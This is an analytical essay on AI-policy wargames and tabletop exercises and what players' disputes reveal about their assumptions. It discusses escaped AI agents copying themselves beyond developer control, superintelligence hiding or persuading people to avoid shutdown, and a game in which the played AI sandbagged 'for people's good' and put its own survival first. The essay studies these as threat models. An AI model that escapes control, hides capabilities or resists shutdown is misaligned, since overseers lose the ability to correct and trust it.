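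Where the model is running also matters. An agent can break into another company's network while the model that produces its decisions stays on the developer's machines. The July agents were OpenAI test jobs, so blocking the model's output should have stopped them from planning anything further, though programs they had already left on other machines might have continued. If an agent has copied the model to a server elsewhere, the copy can run without the developer's permission. Requests to the copy go to that server, which Control Room has no connection to.

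Two players who disagree about an off switch may just be thinking of different machines. The facilitator could ask each player which machines they mean and who controls them.

Finding every copy gets harder as their number grows. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any one copy, and each search succeeds or fails independently.

| Copies outside the developer's machines | Chance of finding all of them |
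|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |

With 1,000 copies, investigators would miss ten on average. If those ten doubled every hour, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven hours. In real searches, the chances of finding each copy are not independent, since one clue may reveal hundreds of copies or one hiding place may conceal them. Copies of a large model also need powerful computers, which makes them easier to find. A player who expects only a few copies can therefore reasonably be much more confident that investigators will find them all than a player who expects thousands, even if they agree about how good the investigators are.

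In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI recognises that developers don't control everything. It asks governments to require developers, model hosts, organisations that offer models to customers, and users to secure the systems they each control. This spreads responsibility beyond developers, but a criminal running a stolen copy of a model is unlikely to comply.

### Can a government control an AI through its developer?

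In the European exercises, a company funded by the government had developed the model. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the exercises together.

In the first turn, criminals used the fictional model FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the senior officials playing the cabinet had no trustworthy way to evaluate it themselves. Shamir and colleagues write that the government had to rely on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and that might be biased. The government also had a reason not to scrutinize the model closely, because it had publicly backed the developer, and acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic harm.

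Suppose the developer promises to fix FlowGPT's safeguards by Friday. An economy minister accepts the promise, while an interior minister wants to suspend the service tonight. They may disagree about whether the developer is telling the truth or whether the fix will work. Or the economy minister may privately expect the fix to fail but think suspending a national champion would do more damage than another week of attacks. Asking both ministers what they would do if an independent laboratory had confirmed the developer's assessment would help separate these possibilities.

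Players also debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a more routine problem, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. The debate was partly about control, because a government can often use powers in an emergency that it can't use otherwise. A minister who wants to seize control of the developer's servers has to argue that the crisis is serious enough to justify it.

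The rival model in the second turn had few safety constraints and was open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In the first turn, the government could press FlowGPT's developer to block criminals' accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures would stop criminals from using a copy they had already downloaded. They can also alter the copy to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't see what they ask it to do.

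The change tests an assumption behind the advice in the first turn. Players' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure included limits on who could use the model and mock attacks to find weak points. Limiting access works only if someone controls the model, but mock attacks can reveal weaknesses whichever model the criminals use, so they still make sense after the rival appears. If a player dropped the access limits in the second turn but kept the mock attacks, their original advice probably depended on the developer's control over FlowGPT. But the player might also have changed their mind simply because the attacks had continued.

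Players considered whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Wider sharing is more appealing when the model is open-weight, since criminals can run it in a country outside the trusted group. One argument for secrecy is that an adversary might use the intelligence to improve its own attacks.

### What has changed for European governments

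RAND published its account of these exercises on 1 July 2026. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

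These powers weaken the assumption that a European government has to accept whatever the developer tells it. They might also make it easier to act against a national champion, because a cabinet could leave an unpopular decision to Brussels. They help less in the second turn. The Commission can fine the company that released an open-weight model, but a ban on selling the model doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded.

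A government can also have legal authority over AI without the technical ability to evaluate it. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, an opinion piece from the think tank CEPA, argues that Europe has the authority but lacks trusted facilities for evaluating sensitive models on terms that companies and security agencies would accept. The piece is about Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, a model the company initially withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The UK institute's access to Mythos gives the argument some support. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

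Six days is a short time to evaluate a model but a long time for a cabinet to wait during a cyberattack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that France and Germany have each set up an AI safety institute. But an institute can't begin testing a closed model until it has access. Players who argue over whether government can evaluate a model should therefore say whether they mean by next year or within hours.

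FlowGPT also gives the players influence that many real European governments lack, because its developer has received public money. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could help a government get more information from a developer. In *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), Csernatoni and Pawlak urge the EU to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. A minister's threat to withdraw public money would worry FlowGPT's developer much more than an American company that had never received any.

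Outside evaluators have gained more access to two of those companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

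Outside evaluators can now check these companies' claims, so players who assume that nobody can are wrong. But the evaluators work within terms they have agreed with the companies, so players may also be wrong to assume that a government can get an independent answer during a crisis. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such disclosures help officials prepare, but they depend on the company finding and reporting incidents.

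The quality of a company's evidence is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework for them, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An interior minister could accept every statement in a finished safety case and still doubt that it covered everything the model might do.

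### Should governments restrict models or pursue the people who misuse them?

The Viral Uplift players had to decide whether to control AI models or their users. In the scenario that Shenk and colleagues describe, an AI-generated virus was accidentally released while several governments and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons.

Players' advice depended on whether they thought AI was a "force multiplier" that makes existing biological threats worse or a "game changer" that alters the kind of biological threat a government faces. It also depended on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on particular people, groups or states that might use biological weapons. Shenk and colleagues list these as separate issues, but a player's view of the first could easily affect their view of the second.

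A player who expects AI to help groups that could already attempt an attack has good reason to pursue those threat actors, while a player who expects AI to make attacks possible for many more groups has good reason to restrict models. Suppose intelligence agencies can closely watch 50 groups. If 20 groups could already attempt an attack and AI doubles each one's chance of success, the agencies can watch all 20. If AI makes an attack possible for 2,000 groups, they can watch only one in forty.

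A player who believes that AI has changed the threat completely may still think that dangerous models are already open-weight and that new restrictions would come too late. That player could want better disease surveillance, which helps regardless of who made the virus or which model they used. Players identified biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to improve. As with the simulated attacks in the European exercises, people who disagree about controlling models can agree on improving it.

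Watching hostile groups also won't necessarily prevent an accident like the one in the scenario, since accidents can happen at laboratories that nobody considers hostile. Restrictions on models, meanwhile, could slow legitimate research. Shenk and colleagues report that players' judgements also depended on the tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. Two players could agree on how much a restriction would reduce the danger and still disagree about whether that was worth the lost research.

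Evidence about real misuse could resolve part of this dispute. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) looked at AI in cyberattacks and found that most work over the previous three years had assessed what models can do before release. By comparison, governments have little structured reporting on how attackers use AI and with what effects. The Forum thinks policymakers should now assume that attackers use AI and ask how much capability it adds. That is close to asking whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, although evidence about cyberattacks may not apply to biology.

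Tests of models alone can't establish how many groups are dangerous, because a model with a high score might add little for criminals who were already skilled, while one with a modest score might help thousands of beginners. Players who disagreed about the number would at least be arguing over the same figures if they had reports on who was misusing models and with what results.

### When should an AI act without human approval?

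A person who must approve each action can prevent an AI from making a serious mistake, but may be too slow to stop an attack. The US Army explored this problem in its AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 in May 2026, with executives from 14 technology companies and staff from US Cyber Command. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had turned into a cyberwar. An adversary's AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond.

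Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the exercise based on what officials told reporters. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, called it unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster". His main lesson was that the Army needed a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents, which would presumably set out how much the agents may do alone in different situations.

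The officials described questions and lessons but no disagreement between participants, possibly because of the format. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and then answered questions from officers and officials, so the executives had less reason to challenge one another than players in a cabinet discussion would. Companies that sell AI tools also have a commercial interest in the Army letting those tools do more, though the account doesn't say what each executive recommended.

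The case for more autonomy in wartime depends on several assumptions, which a simple model can separate. Let s be the share of alerts that are real attacks, D the extra damage from waiting for a person to approve a response to a real attack, and F the damage from responding to a false alarm, for example by disconnecting a healthy network. If the person always recognises false alarms, letting the AI act alone is better when:

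**s × D > (1 − s) × F**

| Situation | s | D | F | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | Wait for approval |
| War | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Let the AI act |
| War, with troops relying on the network | 0.8 | 10 | 50 | 8 | 10 | Wait for approval |

The first two rows support reducing human involvement in wartime, because more of the alerts are real. In the third row, war also makes mistakes more harmful, so the advice returns to keeping human approval. An officer who wants the AI to act and another who wants to keep human approval could therefore agree about the enemy, the speed of the attack and the AI's accuracy, and disagree only about what happens to soldiers when the AI disconnects the wrong network.

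The model also assumes that people are good at spotting false alarms. If a tired officer approves half of them, human approval in the third row prevents 5 units of damage but adds 8, so the AI should act alone. A player who defends human approval should be able to say how many alerts one person can examine in an hour and how many mistakes they would catch. The Army could measure both, and it plans to have two cyberdefence units test some of the tools suggested in the exercise.

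OpenAI has already automated one decision of this kind by letting its monitoring models pause a research job without waiting for a person. A false alarm there usually delays an experiment, which is less serious than losing a military network, so the example gives little support for autonomy in the Army's case. The example also involves an AI that stops another AI from acting, whereas the Army is considering agents that act on its networks.

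In every Robot Insurgency run, some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI-enabled defences. Those players had just seen AI agents escape human control, so they seem to have assumed that the defensive AI would be easier to control than the attacker. A facilitator could test this by asking what they would do if the defensive system stopped following orders.

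### What if the organisers decide that control is possible?

Players can't argue in the same way about whether AI can be controlled when the scenario has settled the question. CIGI's Canadian workshop on 26 March 2025 brought together about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers built their scenarios from three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control advanced systems, and how many developers are at the frontier.

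Some of the scenarios assume that people can control artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In one, two or more companies or governments control ASI systems and may go to war. In another, a single company or government has the only ASI and could impose a global tyranny. A third scenario assumes that nobody can control ASI, so humanity's survival is in danger.

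In their account of the workshop, CIGI's researchers call it "highly unrealistic" to expect reliable human control of an ASI on current trends. They include versions of the scenarios with a controllable ASI to make that assumption explicit and to show what could go wrong even if it were true. These are the researchers' own views, from scenario descriptions adapted from a paper that participants received beforehand, so they show the designers' assumptions rather than a dispute between players.

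Specifying in each scenario whether AI can be controlled can still help participants find disagreements. A defence official who thinks AI will remain a tool has to say what Canada should do if it can't be controlled. An AI researcher who expects people to lose control of AI has to consider who would hold power if they kept control. But if the two then recommend different policies for Canada today, the organisers need to ask how likely each thinks the scenarios are.

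CIGI's researchers also discuss a last resort far more drastic than the shutdowns in Robot Insurgency. If an ASI began to escape, governments might isolate or destroy its data centre. If it had already escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and every computing facility it could have infected, perhaps for a long time. The researchers recommend non-digital backups in case this happens, but they consider prevention far safer because an emerging ASI might hide until it was too strong to stop, or persuade people not to act against it.

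They therefore recommend that no one develop AGI or ASI until a legitimate and qualified process has found the global risk tolerable, which would require cooperation between the United States and China. This avoids having to find escaped copies but depends on governments detecting secret projects. A player who doubts that the United States could find every copy of a rogue AI might also doubt that inspectors could find every data centre training one. Finding the data centres may be easier, because a large training run needs a great deal of electricity and specialised hardware, while a finished model can run on much less.

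## What do role-playing games assume about how AI will behave?

CIGI's researchers could write into a scenario whether people control an AI. In a game where an AI takes part for several rounds, someone also has to decide what it does each time players threaten it, trust it or ask it for help. The designers can write a rule, roll dice or ask a person to play the AI. Each method gives a definite answer to a question experts disagree about.

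In the grid game, the science adviser expects the system to resist if operators try to take over, and the energy minister doesn't. If the rules make the system copy itself whenever it detects a threat, the designers have built the science adviser's view into the game. If the system resists when a die shows one or two, they have set the chance at one in three, which the adviser may think too low and the minister too high. If a participant plays the system, whether it resists depends on what that person thinks such a system would do.

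In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues' scenario fixes everything the AI does. The post *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes a hobby game in which the players are the AI. One rule requires the AI to maximise its score, which in one setting counts expressions of human happiness. A player who thinks advanced AI would have inconsistent goals cannot act on that belief without breaking the rules.

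### When a participant plays the AI

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The group also runs a tabletop exercise that follows a similar course. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a facilitated game with roles such as the US president, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company.

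A European game starts in April 2027, according to the project's description quoted in a Meetup listing. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. The designers have therefore already decided how soon very capable AI arrives, how close China is and whether a company can keep its model secure. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had to judge the first two for themselves.

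Steven Adler, an AI researcher, wrote in 2025 about playing the AI in this exercise. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a president, a White House chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players could object that this pace was absurd, but their objections would not change it.

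Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He explains that he and the AI 2027 team believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values.

A sceptic could accept the use of dice but reject the odds the designers chose. Suppose the AI takes over in 80% of games where it has bad values and 10% of games where it has good ones. If the designers make good and bad values equally likely, the AI will take over in 45% of games. If they make bad values five times as likely as good ones, it will take over in about 68%. This difference could arise even if players behaved the same way in both versions, so counting takeovers would mostly reflect the designers' odds and reveal little about real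 AI.

Outsiders can't easily check those odds. A reader replying to the group's post complained that the public summary of the exercise contained "precious little mechanical information". One player reported that in another session, the AI's goals came from a range that included aligned goals (those its developers intended), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. A player from a different session thought the range used there was optimistic.

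After the dice roll, the AI's behaviour is up to the person playing it. Adler points out that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that a real one would probably have made better plans. The AI could also seem more powerful than a real one if the other players give way because they believe a superintelligence would have persuaded them. After a game in which the AIs won partly through persuasion, one player doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercises.

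There is some evidence that role play helps predict what people will do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which groups acted out real conflicts. Their decisions matched what the parties had actually done much better than the forecasts of people who only tried to imagine the other side's point of view. But the role players in that research were playing other people, and the researchers could compare their decisions with real ones. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a person playing a superintelligence.

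Some organisers also use announcements to introduce assumptions about AI. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. The leaders played four rounds in three hours, and after the second round the organisers announced that American labs had developed AGI.

Before the announcement, animal advocates had organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company, and it worked briefly. Once the labs had AGI, the employees became replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The game's organisers concluded that AGI had ended tech workers' leverage, but that depends on the assumption that AGI can immediately do the work of a company's staff. A Two Moonshots player who expected businesses to take years to adopt AGI would have disputed that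 assumption. The game's organisers say the game was only as good as participants' ability to model their characters' perspectives.

### What players' stories reveal about their expectations

Players have described several AI Futures games in online discussions. The accounts are short and some are second-hand, so they are best treated as anecdotes.

In one game, the AI on the Western side was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI said something to the effect that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

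These players apparently expected a well-meaning AI to show its abilities when asked, while the person playing the AI thought it might withhold them for people's good. They disagreed about whether an aligned AI should obey, but apparently didn't say so during play, because the others took the AI's refusal as proof of bad intentions. A facilitator could have revealed this disagreement by asking everyone, before the AI's values became public, what they thought it wanted and what it would have done differently if it wanted the opposite. The story can't show how a real aligned model would behave, since a person chose to withhold the AI's abilities.

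In another game, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build much more capable successors because they doubted that they could control them. Whoever played them expected a misaligned AI to have the same problem with its successors that people have with it. Readers of the story disagreed about whether that was likely:

- One argued that an AI would face the same pressures as human developers. It might reason that a competitor's AI would go ahead anyway, or persuade itself that its methods of control were good enough.
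- Another replied that more capable AIs would become less uncertain about the danger and better at coordinating with one another, so they would find it easier to stop.
- A third thought that an AI slightly more capable than people might solve the control problem, in which case it would have no reason to refuse.

The readers disagreed about how hard alignment is and whether rival AIs can cooperate. The game could not settle either question, but researchers can study both. For example, they could test whether current models will help train a successor with different goals.

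One player compared two games in which different governments were cautious about AI. In the first, a competent US government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and humanity won easily. In the second, China was the cautious and competent power, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed the difference to the United States' greater computing power and influence over other countries. If talks failed, the United States could probably win the race, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. A cautious China had nothing to offer an American government that wasn't worried about losing control of AI.

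This explanation is plausible, but two games are weak support for it. The AI's goals came from a random draw, and different people may have played the main roles. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time. Another participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal and wanted to try again. If so, the ending may reflect one player's negotiating more than China's position.

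A reader of the account of the second game questioned its picture of AI, expecting the future to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals because much of what an AI pursues comes from the instructions it is given for a task. A participant answered that most copies would have similar instructions because a few companies own most of the computers. In the game, the copies in one company's data centres made up a fifth of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. Both accepted that instructions affect an AI's goals but disagreed about how varied the instructions would be, which researchers could investigate by studying how companies deploy AI today.

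Players can also share an assumption without examining it. The blog post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*. After an AI openly went rogue, the players reached an international agreement to unplug every server. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone, so they judged they had lost.

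Their judgement depended on at least two beliefs: that such a capable AI could run on a few computers, and that it could regain power from there without anyone stopping it. An engineer who thought the AI would need a large data centre might have declared the same game a victory. According to the post, the players may also have hurt their chances by unplugging other AIs that might have opposed the rogue one. Because the players mostly agreed, an analyst looking only for disputes would miss the beliefs behind their judgement.

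### How Intelligence Rising turns assumptions into rules

Intelligence Rising is about the governments and companies that race to build AI, and nobody has to play the AI itself. It has a more detailed published record than the AI Futures exercise. The game began in 2017 as an unstructured role play, and its results depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". The designers added fixed rules from 2019.

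Four teams usually play: the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It commits to these choices before it knows what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

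Players choose research projects from a technology tree, a chart of AI advances in which a team must complete earlier advances to unlock later ones. The highest of its four levels is radically transformative AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be an AGI that pursues its own goals or a collection of more limited AI services.

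Teams can keep their policy actions and research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. Secrecy makes espionage and broken promises possible, but it also hides rulings from players who might dispute them. If the facilitator rules that Alphabet's secret project has succeeded, the Chinese team can't object that it needed more computing power, because they don't know about it. In the early version of the game, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts in the debriefing, which gave players a chance to object afterwards.

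When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll usually determines whether the AI is safe. If several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 49% with two teams and 34% with three.

Rolling separately for each AI system assumes that one can fail while another succeeds. If every company relied on the same safety method, all the systems might be safe or unsafe together. The chance of a good ending would then stay at 70% however many companies deployed. A player who believed this would worry less than the rules imply about several companies finishing at the same time, and more about companies copying one another's methods.

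The games described so far handle the AI's behaviour in different ways:

| Game | What the designers fix | What the dice affect | What people decide during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Everything the AI does | Nothing | How the government should respond |
| AI Futures exercise | The starting point and the pace of AI progress | The AI's initial values | What the AI does with those values |
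| Intelligence Rising | The order of AI advances | Whether the final AI is safe | What governments and companies do, and how the facilitator judges the AI's safety |
| The Treacherous Turn | The AI's goal | Some results | How the AI pursues its goal |

### What Intelligence Rising players seemed to disagree about

The 43 games ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve patterns in them. Three concern conflicts between companies and governments, companies' attitudes to safety, or expectations of AI, so they may reflect disputes. Another finding, about players' views of AI progress, comes from the facilitators' reflections.

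The American government team often wanted a technology company to develop autonomous weapons. The company's players discussed the request and sometimes refused. In quite a few games they agreed in return for resources, and they often did the work in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this as a common source of tension, but they don't give the players' reasons. Some may have thought the weapons would malfunction or start a war by accident, which is an assumption about AI. Others may have thought it wrong to build them, feared that the company's researchers would resign, or wanted more resources in return.

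Companies also told governments that safety was important while neglecting it in their own research. They used most of their capacity to make AI more capable, then rushed to complete the missing safety projects near the end. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to delay. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay, although many players knew about those concerns from their own backgrounds.

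Players who took the danger seriously could still have had reasons to deploy. The rules gave each team its own victory conditions, so some may have been playing to win. Others may have been portraying how they expected a real company to behave. A player who cared only about humanity might also have deployed out of fear that a less careful rival would do so first. Suppose a team's AI has a 70% chance of being safe if deployed now and a 90% chance after a delay, while a rival's has a 40% chance, and only the first system deployed matters. Delaying is then more dangerous than deploying now if the rival has more than a 40% chance of deploying first during the delay.

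The same difficulty applies to players who did promote safety. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this might reflect the players' own opinions or a cynical attempt to gain "soft power", one of the resources in the game. Players acting as the Chinese government generally gave safety a high priority, at least as high as the American team did. But most players came from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, so their portrayal shows what they expected of China and is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

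The facilitators report that participants arrived with a broad range of views about how AI would progress, usually held with some confidence. During play, they came to appreciate how uncertain the future was. The designers had deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, partly so that players would experience rapid change. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that experts disagreed significantly about the pace, and they told players in every debriefing that the game was biased towards fast progress. By 2025 the designers thought the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate.

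CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Cambridge research centre where part of the team worked, says the game lets decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". The game did test the assumption that progress would be slow, but it couldn't test the opposite assumption because its technology tree had no way to show what would happen if progress stalled. Players may have become less confident because they heard good arguments, or because they had just spent an afternoon in a world where AI advanced quickly. The facilitators based their account on impressions from talking to players, and they mention separate research that uses surveys and interviews to study the effects.

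The clearest example of players disputing an assumption comes from a discussion of "common misconceptions". Players frequently objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators accept that this objection might reflect a realistic view of how markets work. They also suggest that players might find such an extreme outcome hard to imagine, even though the East India Company offers a historical precedent. They don't report what the players said in reply. Some players may have expected competitors to catch up, and others may have expected a government to seize the company. These expectations imply quite different policies.

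### Who decides whether the AI is safe?

The three facilitators differed slightly in how they decided how safe an advanced AI was and how they made other rulings, such as whether a government could nationalise a company. They ran 20, 19 and 15 games, including some together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make the facilitators' experiences harder to compare. The facilitators also shared lessons, so their conclusions are not independent.

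A modest difference in how facilitators judge safety could have a large effect on the endings. Suppose two teams have completed the same safety projects. One facilitator thinks this gives each AI an 80% chance of being safe, and another thinks 50%. If both teams deploy, the chance of a good ending is 64% with the first facilitator and 25% with the second. Players could make identical choices under each facilitator and leave with opposite impressions of whether safety research is worthwhile.

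Facilitators, like researchers, may disagree about whether safety methods tested on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention only that the facilitators varied. They don't explain how each one judged safety or compare the endings of their games.

Their method was designed to collect the facilitators' recollections. Each of the 17 record forms has a narrative of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. A colleague who had not run the games then gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions and grouped them on virtual sticky notes.

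The questions covered what policymakers needed to know about AI, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how the facilitators' own views had changed, but not what players had disputed. The facilitators would not have heard everything, especially in online games, where teams talked in parallel video calls and exchanged private messages. The findings are therefore limited to what three experienced people remembered and thought important.

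### What would a record of challenges have added?

In the debriefing for the early version of Intelligence Rising, organisers asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved actions. Avin and colleagues called this stage crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report any such records from the 43 games.

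One online game shows how useful written comments from the players and facilitator can be. The four teams had agreed to stop most research on more capable AI, but Alphabet then openly started work on AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China ended up dominating the world. In a list of recurring storylines, this would look like another case of a company breaking an agreement and a rival attacking to stop it.

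The comments show that the war depended partly on a misunderstood rule, which a list of events would leave out. The Alphabet player had wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator thought that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project, and that dice should have decided whether it did, but the move had come as a surprise. The players' comments also help readers interpret the roles, since a member of the American team admitted switching between portraying a realistic administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government.

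A record of challenges would need to include the ruling, the objection, the player's reason and whether the facilitator changed the result. These rulings and objections are invented, apart from the general objection to a company becoming too powerful:

| Ruling | Player's objection | Assumption in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is 80% likely to be safe because the team completed every safety project. | The projects tested weaker systems, and a stronger one could behave differently. | Whether safety methods still work as AI becomes more capable |
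| Two companies' AIs need separate safety rolls. | Both companies used the same method, so both AIs will fail if it fails. | Whether failures are independent |
| One company is now rich enough to ignore governments. | A government would seize it first. | Whether states can control the richest AI companies |

With such records, an analyst could have used the differences between the three facilitators to investigate why players objected. If players objected to the safety odds in only one facilitator's games, the cause might have been how that person judged safety. If they made the same objection in all three facilitators' games, the odds probably rested on an assumption that many players rejected. The analyst could also have checked whether players who worked on AI objected more often than those who didn't.

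Players could disagree with the facilitator's rulings without objecting. Some would be reluctant to argue with the person who designed the game, and others wouldn't know what to object to because some rulings were secret. The facilitator would have to reveal those rulings and the odds behind them before asking for challenges in the debriefing.

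## How much of a dispute comes from the game itself?

Players of Intelligence Rising objected to some rulings, never heard about others, and often played governments they knew little about. Readers therefore have to work out which disputes the same people would have had without the game.

A game can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. Two officials who both think the grid system is dangerous may argue for an hour because one of them has a role that requires defending an energy ministry. Two others may hold incompatible beliefs about the system and never find out, because the briefing has already answered the question or because one of them outranks the other, and the notes will then wrongly show that they agreed.

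Military game designers have worried for decades about problems that come from the game itself. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, catalogued the ways games fail, drawing on experience at CNA and the US Naval War College. They want analysts to check each game's validity, meaning how far its process and results represent real problems rather than artificial ones created by the game. Much of the best evidence about how games create artificial problems comes from psychology, where researchers can run the same discussion many times and change one thing.

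### Do players believe what their roles make them say?

An analyst reading the notes from the grid game may mistake what a player says as energy minister for the player's own opinion. People make this mistake even when they know the speaker didn't choose which position to argue. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had students read short essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real views on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (for). Students who knew that an instructor had assigned each writer's side still gave average estimates of about 44 for writers of pro-Castro essays and 23 for writers of anti-Castro essays.

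As a remedy, a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a US professional body, suggests running a game in stages and moving players between teams from one stage to the next (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). If the players in the grid game swapped ministries, the confident estimate would come from the role if it stayed with the energy ministry, and would probably be a belief if it moved with the person. Some players will find the swap difficult. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of opposing parties.

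A dispute that comes from the players' roles can still be worth recording, because real ministers have roles too. The best evidence for this is the research on acting out conflicts that the designers of Intelligence Rising cited. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to predict the decisions in nine real conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. But when groups of novices acted out the parties' roles with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

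The sample is only nine conflicts, and the researchers chose them. The players may also have reached the same decisions as the real parties for different reasons, and an analyst of disputes needs to know the reasons. Still, the result suggests that when two players argue as ministers but agree outside the game, their argument may be a fair guide to what their ministries would fight about. It is poor evidence of what either player believes about AI.

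### Who is in the room?

Organisers influence disputes before play starts by choosing the players. One of the working group's two teams listed ways to rig a game on purpose, including building teams around players' known biases and recruiting people with a stake in the result. An organiser can have the same effect by accident. In a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the generalist forecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so a disagreement between the experts and the generalists could partly have come from their different social circles.

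Disputes can reflect players' experience as well as their opinions. Weuve and colleagues warn that players in roles far above their own rank, such as a junior naval officer playing the president, tend to drift down to the level they know. By the same logic, the junior analysts who made up most of one Robot Insurgency run may have argued more about technical details than a real Principals Committee would, although the published account doesn't confirm this.

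Designers can compensate for inexperience by giving players information and options that help them perform the role, which Weuve and colleagues call synthetic experience. But the designer writes those options, so if the grid game gives a junior player three ways to shut down the system, the player may never ask whether a shutdown is possible. As a simpler safeguard, organisers could ask everyone for a private estimate before the briefing and publish the spread of estimates along with the players' occupations. Readers could then see whether a group that agreed had included anyone likely to disagree.

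### What the briefing and the facilitator decide in advance

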